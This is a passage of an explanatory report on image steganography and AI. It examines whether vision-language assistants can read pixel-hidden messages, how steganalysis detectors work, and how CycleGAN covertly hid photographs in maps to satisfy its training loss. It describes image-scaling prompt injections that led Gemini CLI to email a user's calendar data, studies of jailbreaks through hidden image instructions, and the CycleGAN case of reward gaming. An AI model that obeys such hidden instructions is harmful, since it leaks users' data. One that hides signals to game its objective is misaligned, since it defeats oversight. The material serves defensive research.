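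If Claude cannot read a message in the last bits of a moderate-sized PNG, then, resizing is not the reason.

### Patterns that appear only after shrinking

Shrinking an image can also reveal something that nobody could see at full size. Suppose software reduces an image to a quarter of its width and height by keeping every fourth pixel of every fourth row. The small picture then contains only one in sixteen of the original pixels, which at full size are scattered dots that blend into their surroundings. Someone who controls those pixels can make the small picture quite different from the large one.

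Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a disclosure by a security company, explains the effect by comparing it to sampling a patterned ribbon at regular intervals as it moves past. If the pattern changes faster than the samples are taken, the samples suggest a pattern that isn't on the ribbon, an effect called aliasing. More careful shrinking methods combine several pixels into each new one, but they can be exploited in the same way if they give some pixels much more weight than others. The common bicubic method, for example, gives unequal weights to the 16 pixels around each point.

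In Trail of Bits' main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, a version of Google's assistant that runs in a text window. When the system shrank the picture, instructions appeared in it, and the model read them as it would any text in an image. The assistant was connected to Zapier, a service that links apps, with settings that approved every action automatically, so it followed the instructions and emailed the user's calendar data to an outside address. The company got similar image scaling attacks to work on Gemini's web page and programming interface, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an assistant from another company.

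The pixel changes in these attacks are much larger than one step. Shrinking an image by keeping every fourth pixel leaves a one-step change the same size, and averaging makes it smaller. Bicubic weights, some of which are negative, can enlarge it, but to less than two steps. Therefore, no ordinary shrinking method could turn the last bits of an image into legible writing.

Trail of Bits considers it futile to look for the safest shrinking method and recommends limiting the size of uploads instead. If a system must change an image, it should show the user the version the model receives, even in command-line tools. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original, so the user saw a different picture from the one the model received. Trail of Bits considers the strongest protection to be asking for the user's approval before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. That would also work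 against instructions hidden in other ways, whereas a preview of an image containing an LSB message would show nothing unusual.

### Whether models notice small differences

Even if the last bits reach the encoder, the model still has to interpret them. Evidence suggests that many models are worse than people at detecting small changes in general, although several of the measurements have problems.

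Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, tested about 50 encoders on plain patches of colour. Around each of 18 reference colours they sampled 500 others, half of which people cannot tell from the reference. They then checked how many of those 250 colours were also among the 250 that the encoder's features placed nearest to the reference. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most about 0.22. A random choice of 250 colours would score about 0.33 under the procedure as they describe it (125 colours in common out of 375 in either set), so the result is hard to interpret. A score below chance may reflect a problem with the calculation as much as with the encoders.

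Their maps of the features are more informative. The features of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, change gradually around each reference colour, and Ehab and colleagues conclude that the model gives less weight to subtle colour differences. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, separates similar colours more sharply. This difference fits their training, since OpenCLIP learned from captioned images and a caption seldom depends on an exact shade.

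Chen, Tian and colleagues tested complete vision-language models more directly in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025). They asked 16 open models whether they saw any difference in contrast between two versions of a photograph. They grouped the changes into six ranges, and people would notice a difference in five of them. In those five, the models answered yes only 10% to 17% of the time on average. In a larger set of tests that included GPT-4o and two Gemini models, they again found models far behind people at perceiving detail. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

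One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, seemed far more sensitive than the others, answering yes in 89% of cases on average. But it also answered yes 75% of the time in the range where people notice nothing, so it may detect very small differences or it may just tend to answer yes. Testing it on pairs of identical images would help to tell which. *DiffSpot* (2026), a test in which models look for small differences between web pages, includes such pairs and finds a trade-off between spotting real differences and not reporting false ones. It also finds that the size of the change in pixel values does not explain how hard a difference is to spot.

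Fine spatial detail can be recovered from the encoder's features, but only part of it appears in the model's answers. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) calls this "digital agnosia", after a brain disorder in which people see an object clearly but cannot recognise it. Even if an encoder preserved all the bits, the model might still be unable to report them.

### Reading through the encoder and reading by code

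Reading an LSB message requires much more than noticing a change. To read one character, a model would need to tell whether each of eight red values is odd or even, keep the answers in order and look up the resulting number in ASCII. A patch of 28 by 28 pixels, which Claude receives as one visual token, has 784 red values, enough for 98 hidden characters. English text takes roughly one token for every four characters, so the visual token would have to hold as much text as about 25 text tokens, in addition to describing the picture.

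The arithmetic doesn't prevent a vision-language model from reading the hidden data. Networks can learn to do this when their training rewards it, as a later section describes. But assistants learn mainly from captions, documents and questions about what images show, and the correct outputs for these don't depend on whether a red value is odd.

Many assistants can also write and run programs, which makes the task easy. The assistant opens the uploaded file and runs the ordinary extraction described in the previous section on its pixel values. It still needs the right channel, pixel order and key, but it doesn't use the vision encoder. If the program works on the original file while the encoder receives a shrunken copy, the program can recover data that the encoder cannot. In *Odysseus* (2025), the assistant extracts hidden data by calling a function that runs a separate decoder.

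An assistant that finds a hidden message may have read it from the image directly or extracted it with code or another tool. A test has to disable those tools to distinguish the two. It also has to allow for guessing, because language models sometimes describe a decoding that never took place and produce a plausible message, especially when the question hints at one.

### What the *Invisible Injections* study measured

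*Invisible Injections* (Pathade, 2025) is the study that comes closest to claiming that models read hidden text through the encoder. Pathade hid written instructions in images and gave them to eight models, including GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Pro Vision and several open ones. He used three hiding methods: an adaptive form of LSB replacement that changes up to three bits per value, a method that alters JPEG-style frequency coefficients, and a neural network. He reports that the combined method succeeded 24.3% of the time.

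Pathade counted a success when the model's answer showed signs of the hidden instruction, judging by keywords and similarity of meaning. The lowest of his three levels of success is a "subtle influence" on the answer. None of these criteria requires the model to reproduce the hidden text, so the 24.3% measures how often the instruction influenced the answer and can't be used as the rate at which models read the hidden text.

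The changes were also larger than one step. The average PSNR was 38.4 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about three steps. If every value in an image changed by exactly one step, the PSNR would be 48.1 decibels. Plain LSB replacement, the method closest to the example in this report, succeeded in only 6.3% of attempts. Pathade measured false alarms using harmless hidden prompts and found a rate of 2.1%. A better comparison would check for the same keywords in answers about unaltered copies of the pictures, because some of those answers will contain the keywords by coincidence.

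Several details suggest that something other than the last bits influenced the models. Pathade combines the three altered images in a weighted average, giving the LSB version a weight of 0.45. If that version changes a value from 200 to 201 and the other two leave it at 200, the average is 200.45, which rounds back to 200. If applied as written, the formula erases such one-step changes before the image reaches any model.

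The results after further processing are just as hard to explain if the models were reading the hidden text. The LSB methods alone succeeded 18.9% of the time before processing and 11.2% after three rounds of compression, noise and rescaling, which destroy almost all of a message stored in the last few bits. Strong JPEG compression, used as a defence, lowered the success rate only to 11.7%, and smoothing lowered it only to 14.2%. Either the larger changes left traces that affected the models in some other way, or the scoring counted answers unrelated to the hidden text.

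The result for visible text makes the second explanation more plausible. Instructions written visibly across the image succeeded only 8.2% of the time, although models of this generation could read clear text in images. If visible writing scores lower than invisible writing, the score probably doesn't measure reading. Pathade attributes the modest success rates to the difficulty of fitting enough meaning into an image, but this can't explain the LSB results. Thirty tokens of English take about 1,000 bits, and his smallest images, at 256 by 256 pixels, have 196,608 last bits.

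The changes may also have been slightly visible. In a test with 150 people, participants picked out the altered image 54.2% of the time. Pathade describes this as not significantly different from guessing, but his 95% confidence interval of 51.4% to 57.0% excludes 50%.

The neural method had the highest success rate, 31.8%, and was trained against the features of the target models. This training may well have influenced the models' answers without putting anything in the image that a model could read out as text, as with the optimised perturbations discussed in a later section.

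*Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports high success at evading safety filters with hidden instructions. But its comparison removes both the LSB message and the reworded question, so it cannot show that the models read anything from the pixels.

### A test that could settle it

A convincing test would hide random characters, because a model can guess an English instruction from the picture and the wording of the question. Its chance of guessing eight random characters from an alphabet of 64 is about 1 in 280 trillion. The images would be lossless files small enough not to be resized, with no copy of the text in the file name or header. The model would have no access to code or other tools. It would also get the same question with clean copies of the images, to measure how often it reports a message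 that isn't there.

Counting only perfect answers would miss a partial ability, so the experimenters should also compare the answers bit by bit. Over 1,000 hidden bits, a model that guesses would average 50% correct with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 55% would be unlikely to come from luck. They could also increase the size of the changes from one step to two, four and eight to find the size, if any, at which the model starts to read the message. A small predictor trained on the encoder's features would show whether the message is lost in the encoder or after it, as the detail is in *Grid2Matrix*.

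Searches of the preprint literature found no test that combines random strings, clean controls and a ban on code. In such a test, current assistants would most likely score at chance on one-step messages, given how they learn and how poorly models have done on much larger differences.

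## Programs that detect one-step changes

A program can often detect that an image contains hidden data without being able to read it. This task is called *steganalysis*, and in the prisoners' problem it is the job of Willy, the warden. He doesn't need the key, the pixel order or the character code. Because he doesn't have the cover image for comparison, he looks for statistical traces that hiding data leaves and ordinary photographs lack.

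### Counting pairs of values

LSB replacement keeps each pixel value within its pair, such as 200 and 201. Westfeld and Pfitzmann used this fact to build a test for hidden data in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems* (2000).

Suppose a grey photograph has 900 pixels with the value 200 and 600 with the value 201. Alice then fills every last bit with an encrypted message. Each of the 1,500 pixels now has an even chance of ending up at either value, so each value gets about 750. If the message takes up only a fraction *q* of the pixels, chosen at random, the expected count follows from a formula in Pak (2013), in *IDC Lecture 15*:

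new count of 200 = (1 − q/2) × 900 + (q/2) × 600

With *q* = 1 this gives 750. With *q* = 0.5 it gives 825, which leaves 675 for the value 201.

The total of 1,500 stays the same throughout, so Willy can work out the figure of 750 from the stego image alone. He then measures how far the actual counts are from it with the chi-square statistic:

χ² = (count of 200 − 750)² / 750 + (count of 201 − 750)² / 750

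For the clean photograph this is 30 + 30 = 60. A full message would produce a value of about 1 on average, and 60 or more only about once in 100 trillion cases, so Willy can rule that out. Counts of 760 and 740 would give 0.27, which is typical of a full message. A close match to the prediction is therefore suspicious. Some pairs are nearly equal in innocent pictures too, so the test adds up the results from all the pairs.

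The test works best when the message fills the pixels in order. Willy can run it on the top tenth of the picture, then the top fifth and so on. The counts match closely until he passes the end of the message, so he also learns roughly how long the message is. A scattered message is harder to find. At *q* = 0.5 the example pair still gives a χ² of 15, so the picture looks clean. Westfeld later improved the test in *Detecting Low Embedding Rates* by combining groups of values, and could detect messages of about 0.2 bits per pixel in colour images.

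### Comparing neighbouring pixels

The chi-square test ignores where each pixel is. In *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images*, Fridrich, Goljan and Du (2001) use position in their regular-singular (RS) analysis. They point out that the last bit plane of most photographs looks random but is still related to the planes above it. RS analysis measures how much of this relationship is left.

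The program cuts the image into small groups of neighbouring pixels, such as four in a row, and measures the roughness of each group by adding up the differences between neighbours:

roughness = |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + |x₄ − x₃|

It then changes some of the pixels in the group by one step and measures the roughness again. The group is *regular* if the roughness has gone up and *singular* if it has gone down. Regular groups are more common in photographs because a small disturbance usually makes a smooth area rougher.

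The program does this with two kinds of flip. The ordinary flip swaps values within the pairs that LSB replacement uses, such as 200 and 201 or 202 and 203. The shifted flip swaps values across those pairs, such as 201 and 202 or 203 and 204. In a clean photograph, both flips give nearly the same numbers of regular and singular groups, because the shifted flip is equivalent to brightening the picture by one step and then applying the ordinary flip, and there is no reason to expect one step of brightness to change the result.

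LSB replacement breaks this symmetry. Take groups of three pixels in which the outer two are 200 or 201 and the middle one is 202 or 203. Neighbours tend to be similar, so 202 is more common in the middle than 203. The group counts in this table are invented:

| Middle pixel | Groups before hiding | Groups after a full message | Ordinary flip | Shifted flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | 300 | 250 | to 203: regular | to 201: singular |
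| 203 | 200 | 250 | to 202: singular | to 204: regular |

Before the message is added, these groups include 100 more regular than singular groups under the ordinary flip, and 100 more singular than regular under the shifted flip. The message removes both surpluses. Over a whole image, the gap (regular minus singular groups) therefore shrinks towards zero under the ordinary flip as the message grows, but widens under the shifted flip.

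Fridrich and colleagues also estimate the length of the message. The program measures both gaps, flips the last bit of every pixel, and measures them again. Let *a* and *b* be the ordinary gap before and after this flip, and *c* and *d* the shifted gap before and after. Fitting curves through these points and tracing them back to where the two gaps would be equal leads to the equation

2(a + b)x² + (c − d − b − 3a)x + a − c = 0

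and the fraction of pixels used by the message is x / (x − ½), with *x* being the root closer to zero. If the ordinary gap goes from 24% of all groups to −24%, and the shifted gap from 32% to 48%, the equation becomes −64x − 8 = 0. So *x* is −0.125, and the message takes up 20% of the pixels.

The estimates were accurate on good photographs. Hiding a message at 5% of capacity in a colour photograph should flip the last bits of about 2.45% of the values in each channel, and the method's estimates ranged from 2.41% to 2.85% for three commercial hiding programs. The method was less accurate on a scanned photograph, where it estimated about 2.5% in each channel before anything was hidden, as if the photograph already held a 5% message.

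Fridrich and colleagues put the detection limit for high-quality images at 0.005 bits per pixel, or about 5,200 bits in a grey image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The 1,000-character text from the earlier example would slightly exceed this limit if placed in a single channel. But their estimates for 331 clean JPEG images had a standard deviation of 0.5%, about the same size as the limit, so messages just above the limit would be hard to tell from chance.

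### Adding or subtracting at random

Both tests depend on LSB replacement being able only to raise even values and only to lower odd ones. *LSB matching* removes this asymmetry. The program leaves a value alone if its last bit is already correct, and otherwise adds or subtracts 1 at random, so a 201 that has to hold a 0 becomes 200 or 202. Bob reads the message the same way as before.

A full message now leaves half of each value's pixels in place and moves a quarter up and a quarter down. If the example photograph also has 950 pixels at 199 and 580 at 202, the new counts are:

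count of 200 = 900/2 + 950/4 + 600/4 ≈ 838

count of 201 = 600/2 + 900/4 + 580/4 = 670

LSB matching does not even out the counts of pixel values 200 and 201, so the chi-square test does not detect it. Ker's *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images* (2005) calls the detectors built for LSB replacement "completely ineffective" against LSB matching, although both methods change the same number of pixels by the same amount.

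LSB matching leaves a weaker trace by smoothing the histogram (the list of how many pixels have each value). Ker used a measure that Harmsen had introduced for colour images. The measure treats the histogram as a sum of waves, numbered from slow to fast, and takes the average wave number, weighted by strength. A full message multiplies the strength of wave *k* by cos²(πk/256), which falls from 1 for the slowest wave to 0 at *k* = 128, so the average goes down.

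This average varies much more from one clean grey image to another than it changes when a message is hidden, so Ker gave each image its own reference, a smaller copy made by averaging every block of 2 by 2 pixels. In clean images, the copy has nearly the same average wave number as the original. Hiding a message lowers this number less in the copy, because the averaging cancels some of the added noise. Comparing the two made detection very reliable on 20,000 JPEG photographs that carried full messages. On 3,000 scanned pictures, which are noisier, detection became possible but was less reliable. For shorter messages, the comparison brought no real benefit.

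### Choosing which pixels to change

Alice can also make fewer changes. Anderson's scheme stores a bit in the parity of a group of pixels, so she can choose which pixel to alter. Coding theory extends this so that one change can set several bits. In the simplest version, three pixels carry two message bits. The first is the parity of the last bits of pixels 1 and 3, and the second is the parity of the last bits of pixels 2 and 3.

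The first three red values in the letter A example are 200, 201 and 199. Their last bits are 0, 1 and 1, so the parity of pixels 1 and 3 is 1, and the parity of pixels 2 and 3 is 0. To send 0 and 1 instead, Alice has to reverse both parities, which she can do by changing pixel 3 by one step. If only the first parity were wrong, she would change pixel 1, and if only the second were wrong, pixel 2. She needs a change in three cases out of four, or 0.375 changes per message bit, compared with 0.5 for plain replacement. With seven pixels and three bits, the rate falls to 0.29. Each message bit takes up more pixels than in plain replacement, so the image can hold less data.

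The same codes let Alice avoid pixels where a change would stand out. In *adaptive embedding*, the program gives each pixel a score, which is higher where a change is easier to detect, and looks for the set of changes with the lowest total. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, explain that changes are easier to detect in blue sky, water, blurred areas and overexposed pixels than in sand, grass or trees. Suppose pixel 3 is in the sky and has a score of 10, while pixels 1 and 2 are in grass and have a score of 1 each. Changing pixels 1 and 2 reverses both parities, as changing pixel 3 would, but the total is 2 instead of 10. Bob doesn't need to know the scores, because he computes the same two parities whichever pixels Alice changed.

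Real programs do this for a whole image at once. In general the message is

m = Hy

where *y* is the list of last bits and *H* is a table of zeros and ones that says which bits go into each parity. *Syndrome-trellis codes* use tables built so that a computer can find a near-optimal set of changes quickly. According to Barni and colleagues, virtually all current hiding methods for digital images either minimise a total cost in this way or minimise detectability under a statistical model. An influential early example was HUGO, which Filler developed with Tomáš Pevný and Patrick Bas for a public contest called Break Our Steganographic System.

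A picture that was once a JPEG also makes a poor cover, even when Alice saves the result in a lossless format. JPEG's rounding allows only certain combinations of pixel values in each block, so a few one-step changes can produce a block that no JPEG file could have contained. Fridrich and colleagues showed in earlier work that such blocks expose even very small modifications.

### The square root law

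According to the *square root law*, the number of bits that Alice can hide safely in an image grows with the square root of the number of pixels. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of an image with four times as many pixels, in which Alice can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection. If 5,000 bits are safe in an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, then 10,000 are safe in one of 2048 by 2048, which is half as many per pixel.

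The reason is that a larger image also gives Willy more evidence. The usual measure of that evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which limits how well any detector can perform:

D = Σ P_c(x) log( P_c(x) / P_s(x) )

Here P_c(x) and P_s(x) are the probabilities of image *x* among covers and among stego images, and the sum runs over all possible images. If Alice changes a small fraction *β* of the pixels, each pixel contributes an amount roughly proportional to β², so the total for *n* pixels is roughly proportional to nβ². To keep the total constant as *n* grows, she has to make *β* proportional to 1/√n, so the number of changes, nβ, grows only in proportion to √n.

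Barni and colleagues note that the law also applies to a series of pictures. If 5,000 bits are safe in one picture, 50,000 are safe across a hundred, or 500 in each. If Alice keeps sending 5,000 bits in every picture, Willy will eventually catch her with near certainty, even though no single picture is enough to detect her.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity* adapted earlier results on series of pictures to a single image and tested the law on three real hiding methods. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, calls the law a robust rule of thumb for imperfect methods. If Alice knew exactly how probable every possible photograph was, she could hide data without leaving a trace, and her safe capacity would grow in proportion to the number of pixels. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* considers it unlikely that anyone will ever achieve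 this for photographs. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking the law "with a pinch of salt" because the result depends on which hiding methods a model allows.

Efficient codes change the law slightly. The rarer the changes are, the more bits each one can carry, since one change can set three bits among seven pixels and four among fifteen. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) therefore gives the safe payload for adaptive methods, in bits per pixel, as

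α = (k / wh) × √(wh) × log(wh)

where *w* and *h* are the width and height and *k* is a constant. Going from 1024 by 1024 to 2048 by 2048 pixels then multiplies the safe message by 2.2 instead of 2. The study warns that the law cannot be applied directly in practice, because a plain picture is much less safe than a textured one of the same size.

### Removing the picture with a filter

Adaptive methods leave no single trace as simple as the evened-out pairs, so later detectors learn from examples. They have trouble isolating the hidden signal because it changes pixel values by only one step, while the values in a photograph vary by dozens.

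The solution is a *high-pass filter*, which predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the error, called the *residual*. Take a smooth row of pixels with the values 190, 192, 194, 196, 198, 200 and 202. Predicting each inner pixel as the average of the pixels on either side gives a residual of 0 everywhere. If hiding raises 196 to 197, the row becomes:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
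|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 190 | 192 | 194 | 197 | 198 | 200 | 202 |
| Residual | – | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | – |

The gradient has disappeared, and the one-step change is now the largest residual in the row. In real photographs, camera noise and texture also leave residuals, so a detector has to gather statistics over the whole image. Many detectors also clip large residuals so that strong edges don't dominate those statistics.

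Until about 2016, the leading detectors were *rich models*, which combine statistics from many residuals. *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions hundreds of high-pass filters. A classifier trained on examples sorts the images into cover and stego. *Convolutional neural networks*, which slide small learned filters across an image, came next. XuNet, from 2016, was one of the first to be widely used, and begins with a high-pass stage. SRNet, which became a standard baseline, learns all its parameters, including its filters, from the training images. Barni and colleagues report that, for the adaptive method HILL at 0.4 bits per pixel, rich models reduced the detection error from 2011 to 2016, and neural networks reduced it further in 2017 and 2018.

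Networks designed to recognise objects are poorly suited to this task because they average neighbouring pixels early on. LSB matching at full capacity adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 steps. Averaging 16 neighbouring pixels cuts this to 0.18 because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. The picture hardly changes, since neighbouring pixels are alike. A steganalysis network computes the residuals and applies a nonlinear step that responds to their size before it averages, so positive and negative changes both count as evidence. Barni and colleagues report that networks trained on ordinary images can still be a good starting point for further training, provided their early layers keep the full resolution.

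### How well current detectors work

SADBench, the benchmark Sun and colleagues used to compare hiding methods, also tests detection. It covers seven methods that hide pictures, five that hide text, and eight detectors. The hiding networks change pixel values by 1 to 17 steps on average, so the results apply more to learned hiding than to pure one-step changes.

The table gives average F1 scores for five of the detectors, each trained and tested on images from the same collection (ALASKA#2 or DIV2K) and with the same hiding method. F1 combines missed stego images and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. Half of the test images contain hidden data, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

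| Detector | Hidden pictures, ALASKA#2 | Hidden text, ALASKA#2 | Hidden pictures, DIV2K | Hidden text, DIV2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM+EC (rich model) | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| XuNet | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| SRNet | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| StegNet | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SiaStegNet | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The two best detectors are almost perfect at finding hidden pictures. StegNet scores 0.997 even against DeepMIH, which changes the values in ALASKA#2 images by only 1.3 steps on average. SRNet's averages are oddly low for a standard baseline. Its accuracy against several methods is almost exactly 50%, which suggests that it failed to learn in training. Sun and colleagues also cite a paper on a different network, CALPA-NET, as their source for SRNet, so their result is weak evidence about the original SRNet.

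Performance can drop sharply when the test images come from a different dataset than the training images. StegNet scored 0.99 at detecting a hiding method called DS when trained and tested on ALASKA#2, but 0.03 when tested on DIV2K. XuNet fell from 0.97 to 0.02, which means it found only one or two stego images in every hundred. The size of the drop depends on the hiding method and on which dataset was used for training. SiaStegNet's score on the text-hiding method CLPSTNet fell from 0.98 to 0.03 when it went from DIV2K to ALASKA#2, but most of the neural detectors stayed near-perfect on two of the picture-hiding methods in both directions.

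Detectors also often fail on hiding methods they weren't trained on. StegNet, trained to detect StegFormer, scored 0.98 on StegFormer but 0.01 on DS and 0.06 on DeepMIH. Training sometimes carries over when two methods leave similar traces. For example, XuNet, trained on a method called CRoSS, scored between 0.86 and 0.88 on three others. Detectors trained on hidden pictures and tested on hidden text, or the reverse, averaged only 0.10 to 0.30.

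Some of these collapses may be less complete than they look. An F1 score depends on the cut-off, the score above which a detector labels an image as stego, and a cut-off that suits one collection can work badly on another. If stego images still scored higher than clean ones, moving the cut-off would recover some of the lost performance. Sun and colleagues report a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off, but only for familiar data.

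Steganalysts call this well-known problem *cover-source mismatch*. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues attribute it to training on carefully controlled image collections in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (2026). *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) found that leading detectors dropped to about 50% accuracy when the training and test data differed.

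A platform that screened its uploads would also face many false alarms, because nearly all uploads contain no hidden data. Suppose 100 out of a million images contain hidden data, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. It would raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Detectors are fast enough for screening. Most of those in SADBench take about 1.5 milliseconds per image, and none took more than about half an hour to train, while DeepMIH took 153 hours.

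### Hidden pictures on social media

Sun and colleagues uploaded ten DeepMIH images to each of three social media platforms and downloaded them again. X and Instagram added no compression in this test, and the hidden pictures could still be extracted. Facebook compressed the images more heavily, and none of the hidden pictures survived.

When Sun and colleagues retrained DeepMIH with a simulation of Facebook's processing, the PSNR of the recovered pictures rose from 9.8 to 20.9 decibels, but they were still rough copies, with a typical error of about 23 steps. Hidden text is more fragile. In separate tests, none of the five text-hiding methods recovered a single message exactly after the images were resized or saved as JPEG at quality 75. Ten images per platform is a small sample, and platforms can change their processing at any time, so the results don't show that X or Instagram would preserve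 every upload.

### What detection reveals about the message

Detecting a message is much easier than reading it. The chi-square test can show where a message ends if it was written into the pixels in order, and RS analysis can estimate how many pixels a scattered message takes up, but neither reveals its content. If Alice used a key both to encrypt the message and to order the pixels, Willy may be almost certain that the image contains 5,000 hidden bits without knowing what the message is.

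The method in *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* tries to reconstruct a hidden picture as part of detecting it, which lets an investigator see why it flagged an image. It detected pictures hidden by networks of unfamiliar design with at least 76.55% accuracy. Against StegFormer, which the paper describes as the most advanced of the hiding methods, it recovered only parts of the hidden picture. Encrypted text would be much harder to reconstruct this way, because its bits look random and lack the edges and smooth areas that a network can learn to reconstruct in a picture.

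## Networks that learned to hide data and read it back

Ordinary training doesn't reward assistants for reading last bits, but other networks have learned to read changes that people can't see, because their training rewarded it. In one early case, nobody intended this.

### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN, a system from 2017, translates pictures from one style into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps. It learns from photographs and maps that are not matched in pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 of each in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph.

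Part of the training score comes from two further networks, the *discriminators*, which learn to tell generated pictures from real ones. F scores badly when its maps don't pass for real. The rest comes from the *cycle-consistency loss*, which checks whether a picture survives the round trip:

cycle loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here *x* is a photograph, *y* is a map, and the double bars denote the total difference between two pictures. Without this term, F could turn every photograph into the same convincing map. The designers hoped the term would make F preserve content, so that a road in the photograph became a road in the map.

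But a map contains less information than a photograph. Photographs with different roof colours and with trees in different places can all match the same map, so G shouldn't be able to recover the original photograph from it. Chu and colleagues nevertheless got back nearly identical photographs, even when they started from photographs that weren't in the training data. In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots appeared as solid grey on the map, yet the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places.

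The map did contain the details. When Chu and colleagues boosted its local contrast, areas that had looked plain showed a fine pattern that a real map lacked. Maps with this pattern scored well on everything the training measured, because they still looked like maps and the photograph could be reconstructed from them. The discriminators also received exact pixel values, so they could in principle have learned to reject these maps, but they evidently didn't learn to do so well enough to stop F from adding the pattern.

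### Disturbing the hidden signal

To find out how the signal worked, Chu and colleagues added random noise to the maps and measured the average change in 50 reconstructed photographs. The change nearly reached its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of about three steps, too little for people to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction.

Noise that varied smoothly across a couple of pixels or more had little effect. Smooth noise raises or lowers neighbouring pixels together, so it hardly changes the differences between them. G must therefore have relied mostly on those small differences, much less on the map that people see.

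In another experiment, Chu and colleagues edited the photograph instead of the map. They pasted a tree onto a grass field, made another version with the tree somewhere else, and had F produce a map from each. They then subtracted the map of the unedited photograph from each, which left two faint patterns, one per tree. When they added both patterns to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees.

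Each pattern spread well beyond the spot where the tree stood, although G still drew the tree after they masked out the distant part of the pattern. The patterns also depended on the picture, and the same pattern sometimes produced no tree when they added it to the map of an entirely different place. In LSB replacement, by contrast, an odd pixel value means 1 in any image.

Chu and colleagues could also make G produce a photograph of their choice by gradually adjusting the pixel values of almost any map. The altered map looked the same as the original. (The next section covers the same technique as an attack on classifiers.) As CycleGAN's training went on, smaller adjustments were enough, so G was becoming more sensitive to faint patterns while F was learning to write them.

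### Taking away the reward

The hidden signal causes problems when people use CycleGAN to make training data. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) wanted synthetic microscope images of cell nuclei to train a network to find nuclei in real images. They drew masks, simple pictures with an ellipse for each nucleus, and used CycleGAN to turn them into microscope images, so that each mask would show where the nuclei were in its image.

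In one bad case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, yet CycleGAN recovered the whole mask from it almost perfectly because the image's fine detail contained a compressed copy of the mask. A network trained on such pairs would learn to predict nuclei where the image shows none.

Utz and colleagues removed the signal by breaking the image into the same wave patterns that JPEG uses, but over the whole image instead of blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. They set the coefficients of the highest 50% of frequencies to zero and turned the result back into an image. Only the cycle loss used this filtered version. The discriminators received the full image, so the fine detail still had to look realistic. A pattern hidden in the upper frequencies could no longer help to recover the mask or improve the score. For the same reason, earlier researchers had put a noise-removing network between the two generators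 or added noise to the images.

With the filter, the mask that CycleGAN recovered from each generated image matched what the image showed. The images still didn't match the masks that Utz and colleagues had drawn, so they used the recovered masks as labels instead. A network trained on the filtered data found nuclei in real images with an F1 score 5.4 percentage points higher than one trained on ordinary CycleGAN data. The filter also removes some genuine fine detail inside the nuclei, which matters little for outlining them but could matter for other tasks.

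### Hiding a message on purpose

At about the same time, other researchers were training networks to hide data deliberately. According to *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021), Baluja's 2017 work was the first to do this at large capacity, hiding a full colour picture inside another of the same size. One network prepares the secret picture, a second merges it with the cover, and a third recovers it. In SADBench, Sun and colleagues found networks of this general kind more stable than most other designs.

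The survey puts Baluja's payload at 24 bits per pixel, compared with less than 0.5 for HUGO. This overstates Baluja's advantage. An ordinary colour image has only 24 bits per pixel in total. If those bits still produce the cover picture, they can't also specify every pixel of another picture exactly, so the recovered picture is an approximation. An approximation is good enough for a photograph but not for encrypted text, where a few wrong bits can ruin the message.

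*HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) hides exact bits instead. Tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that if a network responds so strongly to invisible changes, those changes could also carry useful information. Their *encoder* takes a cover image and a message and produces a stego image. Their *decoder* is trained to recover the message from the stego image alone.

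Training judges the decoder by its message error, the average squared difference between the hidden bits and its outputs. Suppose the message is the letter A, 01000001, and the decoder's outputs are 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9. The squared differences add up to 0.28, so the message error is 0.28/8 = 0.035. Rounding the outputs gives the correct letter, but training continues to push the 0.4 towards 0. The full loss is

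loss = message error + λ₁ × image error + λ₂ × detectability

The image error is the mean squared difference between the cover and stego images. The detectability penalty comes from a third network, which learns to tell the two apart, much like CycleGAN's discriminators. When Zhu and colleagues left this network out, the images had visible flaws. The two λ weights set how much each penalty counts, and were 0.7 and 0.001 in the watermarking experiments.

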